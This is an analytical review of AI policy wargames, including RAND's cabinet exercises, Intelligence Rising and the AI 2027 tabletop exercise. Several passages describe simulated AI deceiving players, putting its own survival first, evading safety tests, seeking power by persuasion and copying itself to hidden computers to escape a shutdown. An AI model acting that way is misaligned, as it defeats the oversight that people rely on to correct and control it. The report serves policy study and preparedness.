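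Two of the four groups discussed the public. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second they also considered what people might do to protect themselves. Some players thought that a threat on this scale might justify something like civil defence, in which civilians would help and might even destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that vigilantes would make the damage worse by wrecking equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need effective public messages whatever it asked people to do.

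Both positions depend on whether an ordinary person can tell an infected machine from a safe one. If people can't, a call to destroy dangerous robots amounts to a call to destroy any robot. The government would have to tell people which machines are infected, which again requires the rapid analysis the players didn't have. Two groups apparently did not discuss the public's reaction at all, which is a little surprising in a scenario that begins with 26 deaths in a major city.

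### The plan the players wanted

Players concluded that the United States would need a response plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, regardless of who had caused the attack. They believed that the government had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities to carry it out.

Work outside the exercise supports this point. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by a different RAND team (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and companies have no common framework for analysing a loss of control and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, says that researchers have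 written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about responding to it. CNAS (2025) judged that the federal government's AI Action Plan left gaps in coverage and open questions about who has the authority to act, and called for more capacity to contain serious AI incidents.

The missing threshold is especially important because players in Robot Insurgency don't have to decide when the evidence justifies acting. At the start of the second turn, they receive confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. In a real crisis, officials would probably get partial and conflicting evidence, and would have to decide when it was strong enough to start disconnecting data centres. An extra turn between the existing two, in which the evidence points to an AI agent without proving it, would test that decision.

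Smith and colleagues plan to change the exercise. In future runs, players may be able to attribute the attack quickly, or the country may already have invested in protecting its infrastructure. RAND may also give players finished playbooks to criticise. The runs with quick attribution could show whether it is as valuable as the 2025 players believed. If groups that know who attacked them still cannot agree on how to treat China, their disagreement has other causes and faster analysis won't resolve it.

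## RAND's exercises on an engineered virus, a Chinese cyber advantage and the response of business

In March and April 2026, RAND published after-action reports on three more scenarios. In two of them, players again acted as the security cabinet, facing a pandemic in Viral Uplift and a sudden Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations in Cyber Surprise. In the third, Business and Civil Society, they played company and civic leaders instead. Comparing the scenarios helps show which requests players make in any crisis and which depend on the roles RAND gives them.

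### A virus that escapes by accident

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. "Uplift" is AI researchers' term for the help a model gives someone trying to do harm. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and nonstate groups race to acquire similar weapons.

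Players therefore had to deal with a disease that was already spreading and with weapons that others might soon have. Vaccines and hospital beds help against the disease but do little to slow the race.

Shenk and colleagues found that players' views of the threat, and the policies they recommended, consistently depended on how they judged a few key issues. One was whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer for biological threats. A force multiplier makes an existing weapons programme faster or cheaper, so the dangerous actors are mostly those that already have trained staff and laboratories, and intelligence agencies can keep watching them. A game changer might let people who have neither build such weapons, or give an established programme something that existing defences cannot stop. Officials who believe this would find their list of known suspects much less useful.

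Shenk and colleagues report that players also disagreed about whether the government would achieve more by limiting access to AI models or by pursuing the people likely to misuse them. The two disputes are connected. Pursuing people is practical when there are few of them, but if AI has made potential weapon makers too numerous to track, restricting the models they all need may be more efficient. Restriction only works while developers control who uses a model, and they cannot regain that control once somebody has published or stolen its weights.

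ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short summary of the RAND report, goes further and says the exercises revealed that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible. It also says that players consistently preferred to build resilience through medical countermeasures, partnerships with private firms and better detection of threats, and that the report stresses the need both to restrict access and to pursue malicious actors. The exercises could not show that containment is infeasible, though players may well have believed it. RAND's designers had written a scenario in which one AI-generated virus already exists and several other actors want their own, which gave players good reason to doubt that anybody could contain the technology.

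A third issue was where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. Nobody released this virus on purpose, so a threat to retaliate against an attack would not have prevented the pandemic. To prevent a second accident, Washington would have to stop other countries from building such weapons, and might have to act against a government that had attacked no one. Acting on early signs of a programme risks a confrontation over a mistaken intelligence report, but another accident may happen if Washington waits for proof of a finished weapon.

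Players also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. The choice is especially uncomfortable during a pandemic, because a model that could help someone design a weapon may also help researchers look for a treatment. The government could exempt trusted laboratories from any restriction, but it would need a quick way to decide which ones to trust.

Despite these disagreements, participants identified better biological surveillance and early warning as the highest-priority need. Such a system is useful whether AI is a multiplier or a game changer, and it also helps against natural outbreaks, so it is a strong candidate for a no-regret action. The scenario may have influenced this ranking, since players who have just heard that a pandemic is under way will wish it had been detected sooner. If the scenario had opened with intelligence about the weapons race and introduced the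 virus later, they might have put something else first.

Surveillance is also limited because it detects a disease only after the release, and it may not show who made the virus or who is working on another. Other capabilities that Shenk and colleagues propose address that gap, including monitoring and analysis of proliferation, and more intelligence and counterintelligence (work to stop foreign spies). Counterintelligence matters because a state that wants such a weapon could save time by stealing an American model or American research. The report also proposes playbooks that apply these capabilities to the issues on which players disagreed.

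### A Chinese lead in cyber operations

RAND's report on Cyber Surprise covers six runs. In this scenario, China suddenly fields an AI system for cyber operations that is better than what the United States has. Players favoured an assertive response but were unsure how much to disclose and how to work with allies.

The designers told these players they were dealing with China, and the groups leaned towards the assertive response that Robot Insurgency's players had reserved for an attack by China. But a country can field a better weapon without using it, and an assertive response to a new capability could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

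A public warning would let hospitals, banks and power companies strengthen their defences and would help explain to voters why the government was acting, but it would also reveal to China that the United States had discovered the system, and perhaps how. The government could instead warn a few critical companies in private, but that would leave everyone else exposed, and the secret might still leak.

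Sharing information with allies poses a similar problem. Allies may have seen traces of the Chinese system on their own networks, so sharing could help everyone understand it. But every government that receives American intelligence gives China another place to steal it from, and in this scenario China's ability to steal it has just improved. The United States could avoid that risk by acting alone, but its allies might then face Chinese retaliation for a decision they had no part in.

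How worried players should have been depends on what a superior cyber system can achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) reviews why publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, such as stealing documents or interrupting a service for a few days. A strategic operation could alter the course of a war or force a government to give way. Sulmeyer expects AI to change all three characteristics, though not equally. China could therefore have the world's best system and break into many more networks without being able to compel Washington to do anything. A player who assumed that technical superiority would bring strategic advantage made much the same leap as those in Two Moonshots who assumed that the first country to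 reach AGI would stay ahead.

Another RAND team had already proposed a way to organise such decisions. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, consider AI systems that can plan and carry out offensive cyber operations. They accept that nobody knows exactly what these systems will be able to do or when, but they think policymakers should expect malicious actors to use them and should settle in advance how to make decisions about them. Their guiding questions cover seven areas of government action:

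- engagement with the private sector;
- diplomacy;
- law enforcement;
- finance;
- commerce;
- the military;
- intelligence.

A list like this would be useful to a group that has agreed on an "assertive response" without saying what it means. Prosecuting hackers, freezing a company's assets, restricting exports and disabling a Chinese network are all assertive, but they require different amounts of disclosure. Prosecutors usually have to present evidence in open court, whereas a covert operation has to stay secret. A cabinet that chose its measures first would therefore have largely decided what to reveal. It would also know which allies it needed, since sanctions are weaker if other financial centres ignore them, while a covert operation may need no partners.

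Hodgson and colleagues at RAND, which runs such wargames, recommend that the government continue to wargame scenarios. They also recommend a larger pool of AI expertise in government and better access to it, more resilient critical infrastructure, and responsible use of AI in cyber defence. All of these would help in Cyber Surprise whatever China intended to do with its system, but a President would still have to decide how hard to push back.

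### Company and civic leaders in place of a cabinet

Participants in the Business and Civil Society exercises played business and civil society leaders dealing with challenges arising from AI, according to Society Speaks' page on the RAND report (2026). With no security cabinet in these exercises, legitimacy and public trust became central concerns.

The roles probably explain much of this. A President can order federal agencies to act and compel some private companies to do so. The head of a union or charity has no such power over the public and depends on people believing what the organisation says. A chief executive can instruct employees but has to persuade customers and investors. Players in these roles would raise trust early because they could do little without it. Only half of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed the public. The public surely matters in both kinds of crisis, so the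 cabinet format may lead players to overlook it.

Two months later, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) developed the subject in RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws on a literature review, interviews and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises. They argue that governments are unlikely to manage the risks of AI in time on their own, because private firms do most of the advanced research, the technology changes faster than regulation, and states do not directly control many of its effects. They also describe what other organisations could do under existing laws and market conditions.

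Cibralic and colleagues suggest the most demanding measures for frontier developers, cloud providers and firms that use AI in high-risk settings. These companies would maintain a separate AI risk function, set up formal routes for escalating concerns, and document safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Smaller firms could begin by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where they use it, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure that a person can override the system when the consequences are serious.

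Large purchasers, investors, insurers and industry groups would reward companies that manage risk well, for instance by writing safety criteria into contracts. Employers, unions, philanthropies and community organisations would prepare for changes in work, help people retrain, strengthen local resilience and provide credible information about AI. Who provides that information matters because of public trust. A worker who distrusts both the government and the AI companies may still listen to a union or a professional body if it has reliable information.

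A weakness in the market part of the plan is that a hospital can choose the safer of two AI systems only if it can tell which is safer, and a developer's own safety case may not be enough to show this. Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there are few records for the severe events RAND has in mind. Buyers and insurers would need some of the same independent testing that players in Two Moonshots wanted for the President.

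Cibralic and colleagues say the literature, interviews and games clearly show that business and civil society are well placed to help. The interviews with people who work in these sectors are probably better evidence for this than the games, because a player who spends two hours as a chief executive or a charity director will look for things that such a person can do, and will usually find some. An exercise could test the claim more rigorously by having these leaders face a decision where the safe choice would lose them a large contract, and recording who still makes that choice.

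### Which requests recur

In every crisis, players wanted to know sooner what was happening. The Viral Uplift groups asked for disease surveillance, the Robot Insurgency groups for rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models, and the Two Moonshots groups for a way to check claims made by China and an American company. These requests require different systems and may need different experts, so a government that adopted "better early warning" as a single recommendation would still have to decide which kind to pay for first.

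Resilience comes up nearly as often. Robot Insurgency players wanted backup services, Hodgson and colleagues recommend stronger infrastructure, and Cibralic and colleagues assign community preparations to civic groups. Resilience appeals partly because people can agree on it without settling who is to blame or how fast AI will improve. This makes it a sensible place to begin, but it also lets a group agree without addressing its hardest disputes.

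Both kinds of player also had reasons to want firmer arrangements between government and AI companies. The cabinet in Two Moonshots wanted to know what a company's system could do, and Cibralic and colleagues want companies to document their safety cases and escalate serious concerns. But a concern that an engineer escalates may still go no further than the company's executives unless the company has agreed when it must tell the government.

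Other requests seem to follow from the players' roles. Only a government can threaten retaliation or withhold intelligence from an ally, so cabinet players naturally discussed deterrence and disclosure, while company and civic leaders discussed trust. But RAND changed both the roles and the scenario in the business exercises, so their effects are hard to separate. Running Cyber Surprise with company leaders would help to separate them. Company leaders might also favour an assertive response, or might first demand the public warning that the cabinet was unsure about giving.

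Matt Chessen and Gregory Smith worked on both the Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift reports, and Smith also led the one on Robot Insurgency. They brought lessons from one set of discussions to the next, so some of the repetition may come from them rather than from the participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check, because a different team used the same method with German, Dutch and French officials. Those officials also wanted independent technical capacity and a structured flow of information from developers.

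Girven promised in October 2025 that RAND would combine insights from across the scenarios into practical recommendations for decision-makers and researchers. RAND does not appear to have published that synthesis by early October 2026. The report by Cibralic and colleagues comes closest, but it concentrates on organisations outside government and mixes results from the games with interviews and published research. A synthesis would be most useful if it counted how many groups made each request and separated the ideas players raised themselves from those in the courses of action RAND gave them. For example, a request for disease surveillance from one group facing a cyberattack would be stronger evidence that players consider it a priority than the same request from ten groups facing a pandemic.

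## Intelligence Rising: a game of states and companies racing to build transformative AI

In Intelligence Rising, players run governments and AI companies that compete for researchers, money and influence. Over four or five hours, their choices, the facilitator's rulings and many dice rolls determine whether anyone builds AGI, who gets it first, whether it is safe and whether a war starts beforehand. RAND's cabinet exercises, by contrast, usually start after someone has built a dangerous system or claims to be close to AGI.

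### From free-form role play to a structured game

Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge got the idea for the game in 2017, when he visited Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and joined a three-person role play about the future of AI. The role play "did not end well", according to CSER's web page *Intelligence Rising*. Avin developed the exercise with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who now teaches at Wichita State University. By late 2019 they had held more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants each.

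*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes these early games as unstructured. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. For about one action in ten, players were supposed to choose something they thought only 10% likely in reality, so that the game would include some surprises. One session ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income, and an AGI that insiders were between 25% and 75% confident was safe. The format produced many stories, but they were hard to compare and depended heavily on one facilitator's view of the world.

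In September 2019 a larger team met in Oxford for five days and turned the role play into a tabletop game with fixed teams, resources and technologies. The pandemic pushed it online in 2020, and in-person games resumed in 2022. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now owns and manages the game. (A 2026 documentary has the same name, but the British Council credits the wargame in it to Marc Warner, an AI company founder.)

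### The rules

In the first structured version, eight players took the roles of the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. Later games sometimes used Microsoft or Baidu instead, and usually had two or three people on each team.

Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: hard (military), soft (influence) and cyber. It also has a supply of AI "talent", which in later versions stands for data and computing power as well as researchers. A turn represents two years. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the set of slides that introduces the game to players, allows about half an hour for each turn, which runs as follows:

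1. Teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two actions, at least one of them public. An action can be almost anything, from a new law to a cyberattack.
3. Each team assigns all its talent to research, or to products and capabilities based on earlier research.
4. The facilitator resolves everybody's choices together. No team knows what the others have chosen when it commits itself.
5. The facilitator describes the world two years later and tells teams privately how their secret projects went.

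Research follows a technology tree, in which some discoveries have to come before others. In the online version, one branch covers language and understanding of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams have to divide their talent between this research and safety research. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build either AGI, which the designers define as an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a broad set of specialised systems that together do what an AGI could. The designers call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

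For each unit of talent on a project, the facilitator rolls a six-sided die, and a 5 or 6 is a success. If a project needs only one success, its chance of succeeding with *n* units is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. That is 33% for one unit, 70% for three and 80% for four.

The facilitator also tracks global stability, which starts at seven out of ten and falls when teams attack one another or allow the side effects of AI products, such as disinformation and unemployment, to grow. An American presidential election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator decides it with dice after considering the economy, unrest and foreign interference.

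A team wins if one of its powers, or its budget, stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative system. Everybody loses if stability reaches zero or if a team develops such a system without enough safety work. Another dice roll usually decides whether the system is safe. If several teams finish their systems on the same turn, each team rolls, and everybody loses if any roll fails. The slides allow for four to six turns, while CSER describes games that often last five to seven turns, covering 10 to 14 years.

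### A turn as it might be played

The cards and most of the actions in this example come from the designers' materials, but the numbers and results are invented. Suppose Alphabet has three units of talent on the first turn. Its players assign all three to a general language model. They publicly open research hubs in Europe and Africa to attract staff, and use their second action to lobby Washington for light regulation. The American team offers more visas to AI researchers and funds a safety institute. The Chinese team publicly invests in chip factories and secretly sends hackers to steal Alphabet's research.

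The facilitator rolls 2, 4 and 5 for Alphabet's project. The 5 is a success, so Alphabet has its language model and gains a unit of talent. It can now develop a text-completion product, which would add a point to its budget, or automated propaganda, which would add a point of soft power. The facilitator then rolls for the Chinese operation, which also succeeds, and tells only the Chinese players that they have a copy of Alphabet's work.

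On the next turn, Alphabet's players think they are ahead and may feel they have time for some safety research, but the Chinese players know they have caught up. If Alphabet develops the propaganda tool, some team will have to use one of its two actions to deal with the disinformation that follows, or stability will fall. The American team is the obvious candidate, but it has an election coming and might prefer to use both actions to win it.

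### The study of 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, looked back on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher had facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. The article appeared in the journal *Futures*, after Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) had released a preprint under the same title. They asked three questions:

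- What do decision-makers and policymakers need to know about AI's role and impact over the next ten years?
- Which storylines, strategies and player behaviours recur?
- How have the facilitators' own views changed?

The data are mostly the facilitators' memories. The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after every game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any games, gave each facilitator their own forms. The facilitators wrote down their answers separately, then met to sort the answers into groups. The study therefore reports that something happened "often" or "in quite a few games", and rarely gives a count.

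It also contains little information about how officials play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the kind of group behind each game, and none is a government body.

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| University course | 7 |
| Think tank or NGO | 7 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Conference | 5 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

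Officials may have attended some of the think tank games or the three in the "other" category, but the researchers did not publish the players' occupations, so we can't tell from this list how many games included officials. All five conferences were part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI risk. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training for such work. The study mainly shows how people like this expect presidents and chief executives to behave.

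### Races and the teams that lose them

When research is public, the companies almost always end up racing. Their players spend a good deal of time telling both governments how much safety matters, then cut corners on safety towards the end of the game. No team in the 43 games delayed deploying a transformative system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

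This is the most striking result in the study, because so many of the players knew the arguments for caution. But it comes from the last minutes of a long game, when a team that waits may lose to another and no one is actually harmed if the gamble fails. Players sometimes agreed to pause development earlier in the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this frequently led to better endings.

In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its transformative AI. Sides usually formed along national lines. Players for China and Tencent tended to sit together and plan their moves jointly without being told to, while American companies cooperated with Washington but deceived it more often. The facilitators think the losing side feels justified in attacking because, without a treaty protecting its independence, a rival's transformative AI looks like a threat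 to its existence. They say running the game has made them much more worried about a war over AI. RAND built its Breakwater game to study the same decision about whether to attack a leading rival.

### Agreements that break down

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and defections were common in those that did. In some games the facilitator ran a "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. Agreements that teams drafted in a hurry near the end of a game often collapsed into cyber or military conflict.

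The rules probably contribute to this. The published victory conditions reward a team for pulling ahead or for building the system, and none rewards keeping a treaty. The defection check also reminds players that they can cheat, which some may not have been considering. A real government would have incentives to cheat too, but it would also have to consider allies, courts and its reputation, which a four-hour game can represent only crudely.

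The facilitators advise recognising the problem early, building trust over years and including strong verification in any treaty. They have also become more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states.

### Theft and sudden crises

Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Often one side led in cyber power and the other in AI research, so the first could steal what the second had built. The victims frequently found out only near the end, too late to rebuild their lead. The facilitators found that cyber power, which teams can accumulate in secret, destabilised the game more than military build-ups, which everyone can see.

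Taiwan was another source of trouble, because its factories make most of the advanced chips that AI companies need. In around a third of the most recent games, China acted against the island mainly because of competition over computing power, and this led to an invasion and the seizure of the chip factories. The seizure set American companies back and slowed AI progress, but did not stop it.

American elections caused a different kind of crisis, because a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often meant that other states could no longer rely on earlier agreements. However, players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's. The facilitators also report that China usually acted more consistently on safety than the United States. Most of China's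 players were from Europe or North America and were less comfortable in the role, so this result may reflect their idea of China more than how its leaders would act.

By the fourth turn, global stability had typically fallen to two or three. The facilitators partly blame government players, who tended to react to problems after they appeared and struggled to think of effective regulation. This is not surprising, since many of these players were students and AI researchers. Officials might have thought of more options, though they might also have seen more reasons why each would take years.

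### What the facilitators admit

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the article. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent. They also differed in how they handled important rulings, such as whether a government could nationalise a company or how safe an advanced system was. Some of the recurring patterns could therefore come from facilitators making the same rulings repeatedly.

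The players were mostly young, educated and affluent. The game focuses on a few giant companies, although start-ups have produced much of the most innovative AI. The facilitators say that players left with changed beliefs, but they base this on their own impressions. They plan to publish a more rigorous study using surveys and interviews.

The game's designers made its technology tree advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly for drama and partly to keep the geopolitics recognisable, but they found that actual progress up to 2024 came surprisingly close to it. This is some evidence that the pace of the game's early turns is realistic, but it doesn't show whether the wars and broken treaties of its later turns are.

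### A session in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025, describes a session closer to the designers' intended audience. Gruetzemacher moderated the game in Paris for twelve former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, with the game set in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

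The argument behind that ruling is plausible. If China can no longer buy advanced chips, it has less to lose from a war that disrupts the factories that make them, and more to gain by capturing them. But Chinese leaders would also have to consider American intervention, sanctions and the chance that any factory they seized would be ruined. The moderator decided how to weigh these considerations, and he had run earlier games in which chips led to an invasion. The players learned what he thought a block would do, which is useful if he is right, but the session gives no independent evidence that he is.

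The teams kept racing. Research breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and on that turn nobody spent anything on safety. One team then deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control through weaknesses in computer security and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

TIME points out that the game's makers expect powerful AI within a few years, think it is very likely to be dangerous, and built both beliefs into the rules. Gruetzemacher said he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The game seems well suited to that purpose, which is different from finding out what officials would do. A moderator who wants players to feel urgency has a reason to rule pessimistically when an outcome is uncertain.

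### Playing towards AGI and playing after it

Because AGI may or may not arrive in Intelligence Rising, players can try to avoid a crisis by funding safety research early, protecting their models from theft or negotiating before anybody has a decisive lead. The facilitator and dice rolls then determine the results. Players in Robot Insurgency, RAND's exercise on uncontrolled AI agents, have none of these choices because the agents are already loose when the session begins. Some RAND groups discussed what the government should have done beforehand, but they could not try it out.

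Because RAND's exercises start after the event, its groups are easier to compare than groups playing Intelligence Rising, who may face completely different worlds by the third turn. A RAND cabinet also has a whole session for questions such as who can order a data centre to disconnect. An Intelligence Rising team, with two actions for every two years, would settle that in a sentence. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another RAND game, closer to Avin's, about how states treat one another while AGI is being developed and deployed.

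Length also matters when the players are officials. A RAND session takes two hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that his team had tried hard to shorten Intelligence Rising and "it just doesn't work", though Axios mentions an abbreviated version of about three hours. The online version requires no travel, but its players tend to lose interest or answer emails. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher still hoped to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration.

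## The AI Futures Project's exercise, built on the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project gives its players only a few months, whereas Intelligence Rising starts years before any team can build AGI. The project is a small forecasting nonprofit headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. In 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed story in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, leading to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one less so, depending on what the American and Chinese governments and other powerful groups decide. In the exercise, players make those decisions.

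According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run more than 30 sessions. Each suits eight to 14 people and takes four hours, though one participant remembered a session that lasted more than six. Anyone can fill in a form to request a session or to run one themselves.

### The starting position

The exercise starts in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI system that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the system's weights and is running its own copy. AI is speeding up research on both sides.

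The designers start there because they consider it the last point in their scenario for which they can make anything close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates a research engineer's work. They also doubt that any AI company's security will soon be good enough to stop China, and they see the race tightening. They expect governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

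This is a reasonable point to bring in players, who may know more than forecasters about how a President or a Chinese leader would behave. But starting after the theft means that players cannot prevent it, whereas an Intelligence Rising team might. The AI Futures Project reports that its sessions always include cyberattacks, but this is weak evidence because every session opens just after a successful one.

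### Rounds, roles and the speed of AI

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session with a dozen people around a conference table. The players had backgrounds in fields such as AI and national security, and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided them. Each round covered a few months of the scenario and lasted 30 minutes, so a four-hour session has room for at most eight.

Adler sat opposite the people playing the US President and the President's chief of staff, and next to a man playing the whole AI safety community. Other sessions have included roles for China, the leading AI companies and Europe. Unlike the members of RAND's cabinets, these players have conflicting goals and can bargain with, deceive or attack one another. A drawback is that one person may have to represent all of Europe, or an AI safety community whose members disagree about most things.

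Adler was told to expect AI to improve as fast as it does in AI 2027. Breakthroughs follow the designers' forecast, whereas Intelligence Rising uses dice to decide them. The designers have since moved their own timelines later. The pace is best understood as a default, since players in some sessions have paused development, switched off AI systems or destroyed data centres. If players do none of these things, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives on schedule, which helps explain why most sessions end with it.

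The players' other decisions lead to varied results. In some sessions the governments are so inattentive that the leading company ends up with most of the power. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. The project does not give counts for any of these outcomes, so its summary shows what can happen under the rules but very little about how often.

### How the AI player gets its goals

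One participant plays the AI, whose goals are set at random. Adler began by rolling dice for his character's values. The роll gave him an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity if it had to pick one. In another session, the AI player drew its goals from a range that included harmful ones, benign ones and mixtures of the two.

The dice reflect the designers' belief, which Adler shares, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend. The human players must decide how far to trust an AI without knowing its goals, much as a real government would. Unlike the silent agents in Robot Insurgency, this AI can negotiate, give advice and lie.

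However, a human has to think up those lies. Adler admits that a real superintelligence could probably devise better plans than his. The AI player may therefore be too weak an opponent, especially in the later rounds. It could also be too strong, because an idea that sounds brilliant at the table might fail in practice, and the facilitator has only a moment to decide whether it works. The participant who recalled the six-hour session wished for more faithful responses to players' creative strategies and felt that the facilitator's quick rulings limited the game.

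### A shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, describes a session in Washington based on AI 2027. The author does not say who organised it. Well-known AI thinkers took part, along with what the essay calls "(ex-)government big shots".

In this game the AI went rogue conspicuously, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. Over a few months they shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers, which is roughly what the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted to do but doubted was possible. By the time they finished, a very capable AI had copied itself to a few computers elsewhere and was hiding. At the end of the game, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else and find a way to expand its power.

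The account suggests that a government able to order a shutdown might still lose if it cannot carry one out quickly. Unplugging everything may also have hurt the players, because some of the other AI systems they switched off might have been able to compete with the rogue one. But this is one game, described by one participant about a year later. The people in the room also judged the game lost without playing on to see whether the hidden AI could get the computers, money and human help it would need, so their verdict mostly reflects how powerful they believed such a system to be.

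### A cautious Washington and a cautious Beijing

Another participant has compared two sessions that changed who was in charge. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the designers expect. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was worried and competent, and considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players behaved roughly as the designers expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

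The participant's explanation is that the United States has more bargaining power than China because it has more computing power and international influence. If negotiations fail, the United States can carry on, probably win the race, and accept some risk that its own AI takes over. China would do badly without an agreement, so it has reason to accept almost any offer that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China could not persuade even an economic partner such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because other countries were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second, it led on safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the danger.

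Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but it had little time, since the game began about nine months before superintelligence. A cautious Chinese government with five years to build chip factories and find allies might have had more to bargain with, so the result depends partly on the starting date.

The AI in the second game was hard to catch because it sought power while keeping to some ethical limits, and it avoided the flagrant misbehaviour that the American companies' safety tests mainly checked for. It also gained influence by persuasion. Once AI advice became good enough, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited disagreements among the people they advised. The participant was unsure whether real systems would be as persuasive as those in these games.

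The AIs' goals included following OpenAI's published rules for its models, which give weight to an operator's standing instructions. So during a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered who was physically at the computers and could write those instructions. Later, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres. Taiwan then became more important, because each month of new chips from its factories added proportionally more to the computing power that was left.

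Two games are too few to show that a pause works only if Washington leads it. The players may have differed in skill, and the AI's goals came from a random draw, so the humans might have won the first game partly because they faced a friendlier AI. The bargaining argument is more persuasive than the results because a reader can check it against what is known about chips and alliances.

### Who has played

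The project's list of past participants includes congressional staffers, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but nobody from the executive branch. The project does not say how many staffers came, whom they worked for or which sessions they joined. The Washington essay mentions "(ex-)government" people, so it is unclear whether any still held office. Some participants play under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there.

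None of these accounts documents a serving executive-agency official taking part, though the project says legislative staff have. Adler does not identify the people who played the President and the chief of staff in his session. The AI Futures Project still wants officials as an audience. On its donation page, it says it is developing exercises "for decisionmakers" alongside its policy recommendations.

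### What the designers took from the games

More than a dozen tabletop sessions with hundreds of people informed AI 2027. Kokotajlo described the process to the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025) in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. His team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to play several games and looked for ideas in what had happened. They considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario but decided to write their own story.

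His favourite example of what the team learned is the lie detector. In one game, players proposed asking their very capable AI systems to design a reliable one, and the team decided that this was probably possible. Two governments that distrusted each other could now test each other's leaders every day on whether anybody was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty more attractive. The President also began testing people for loyalty. Many failed, and the country went through a coup and a countercoup.

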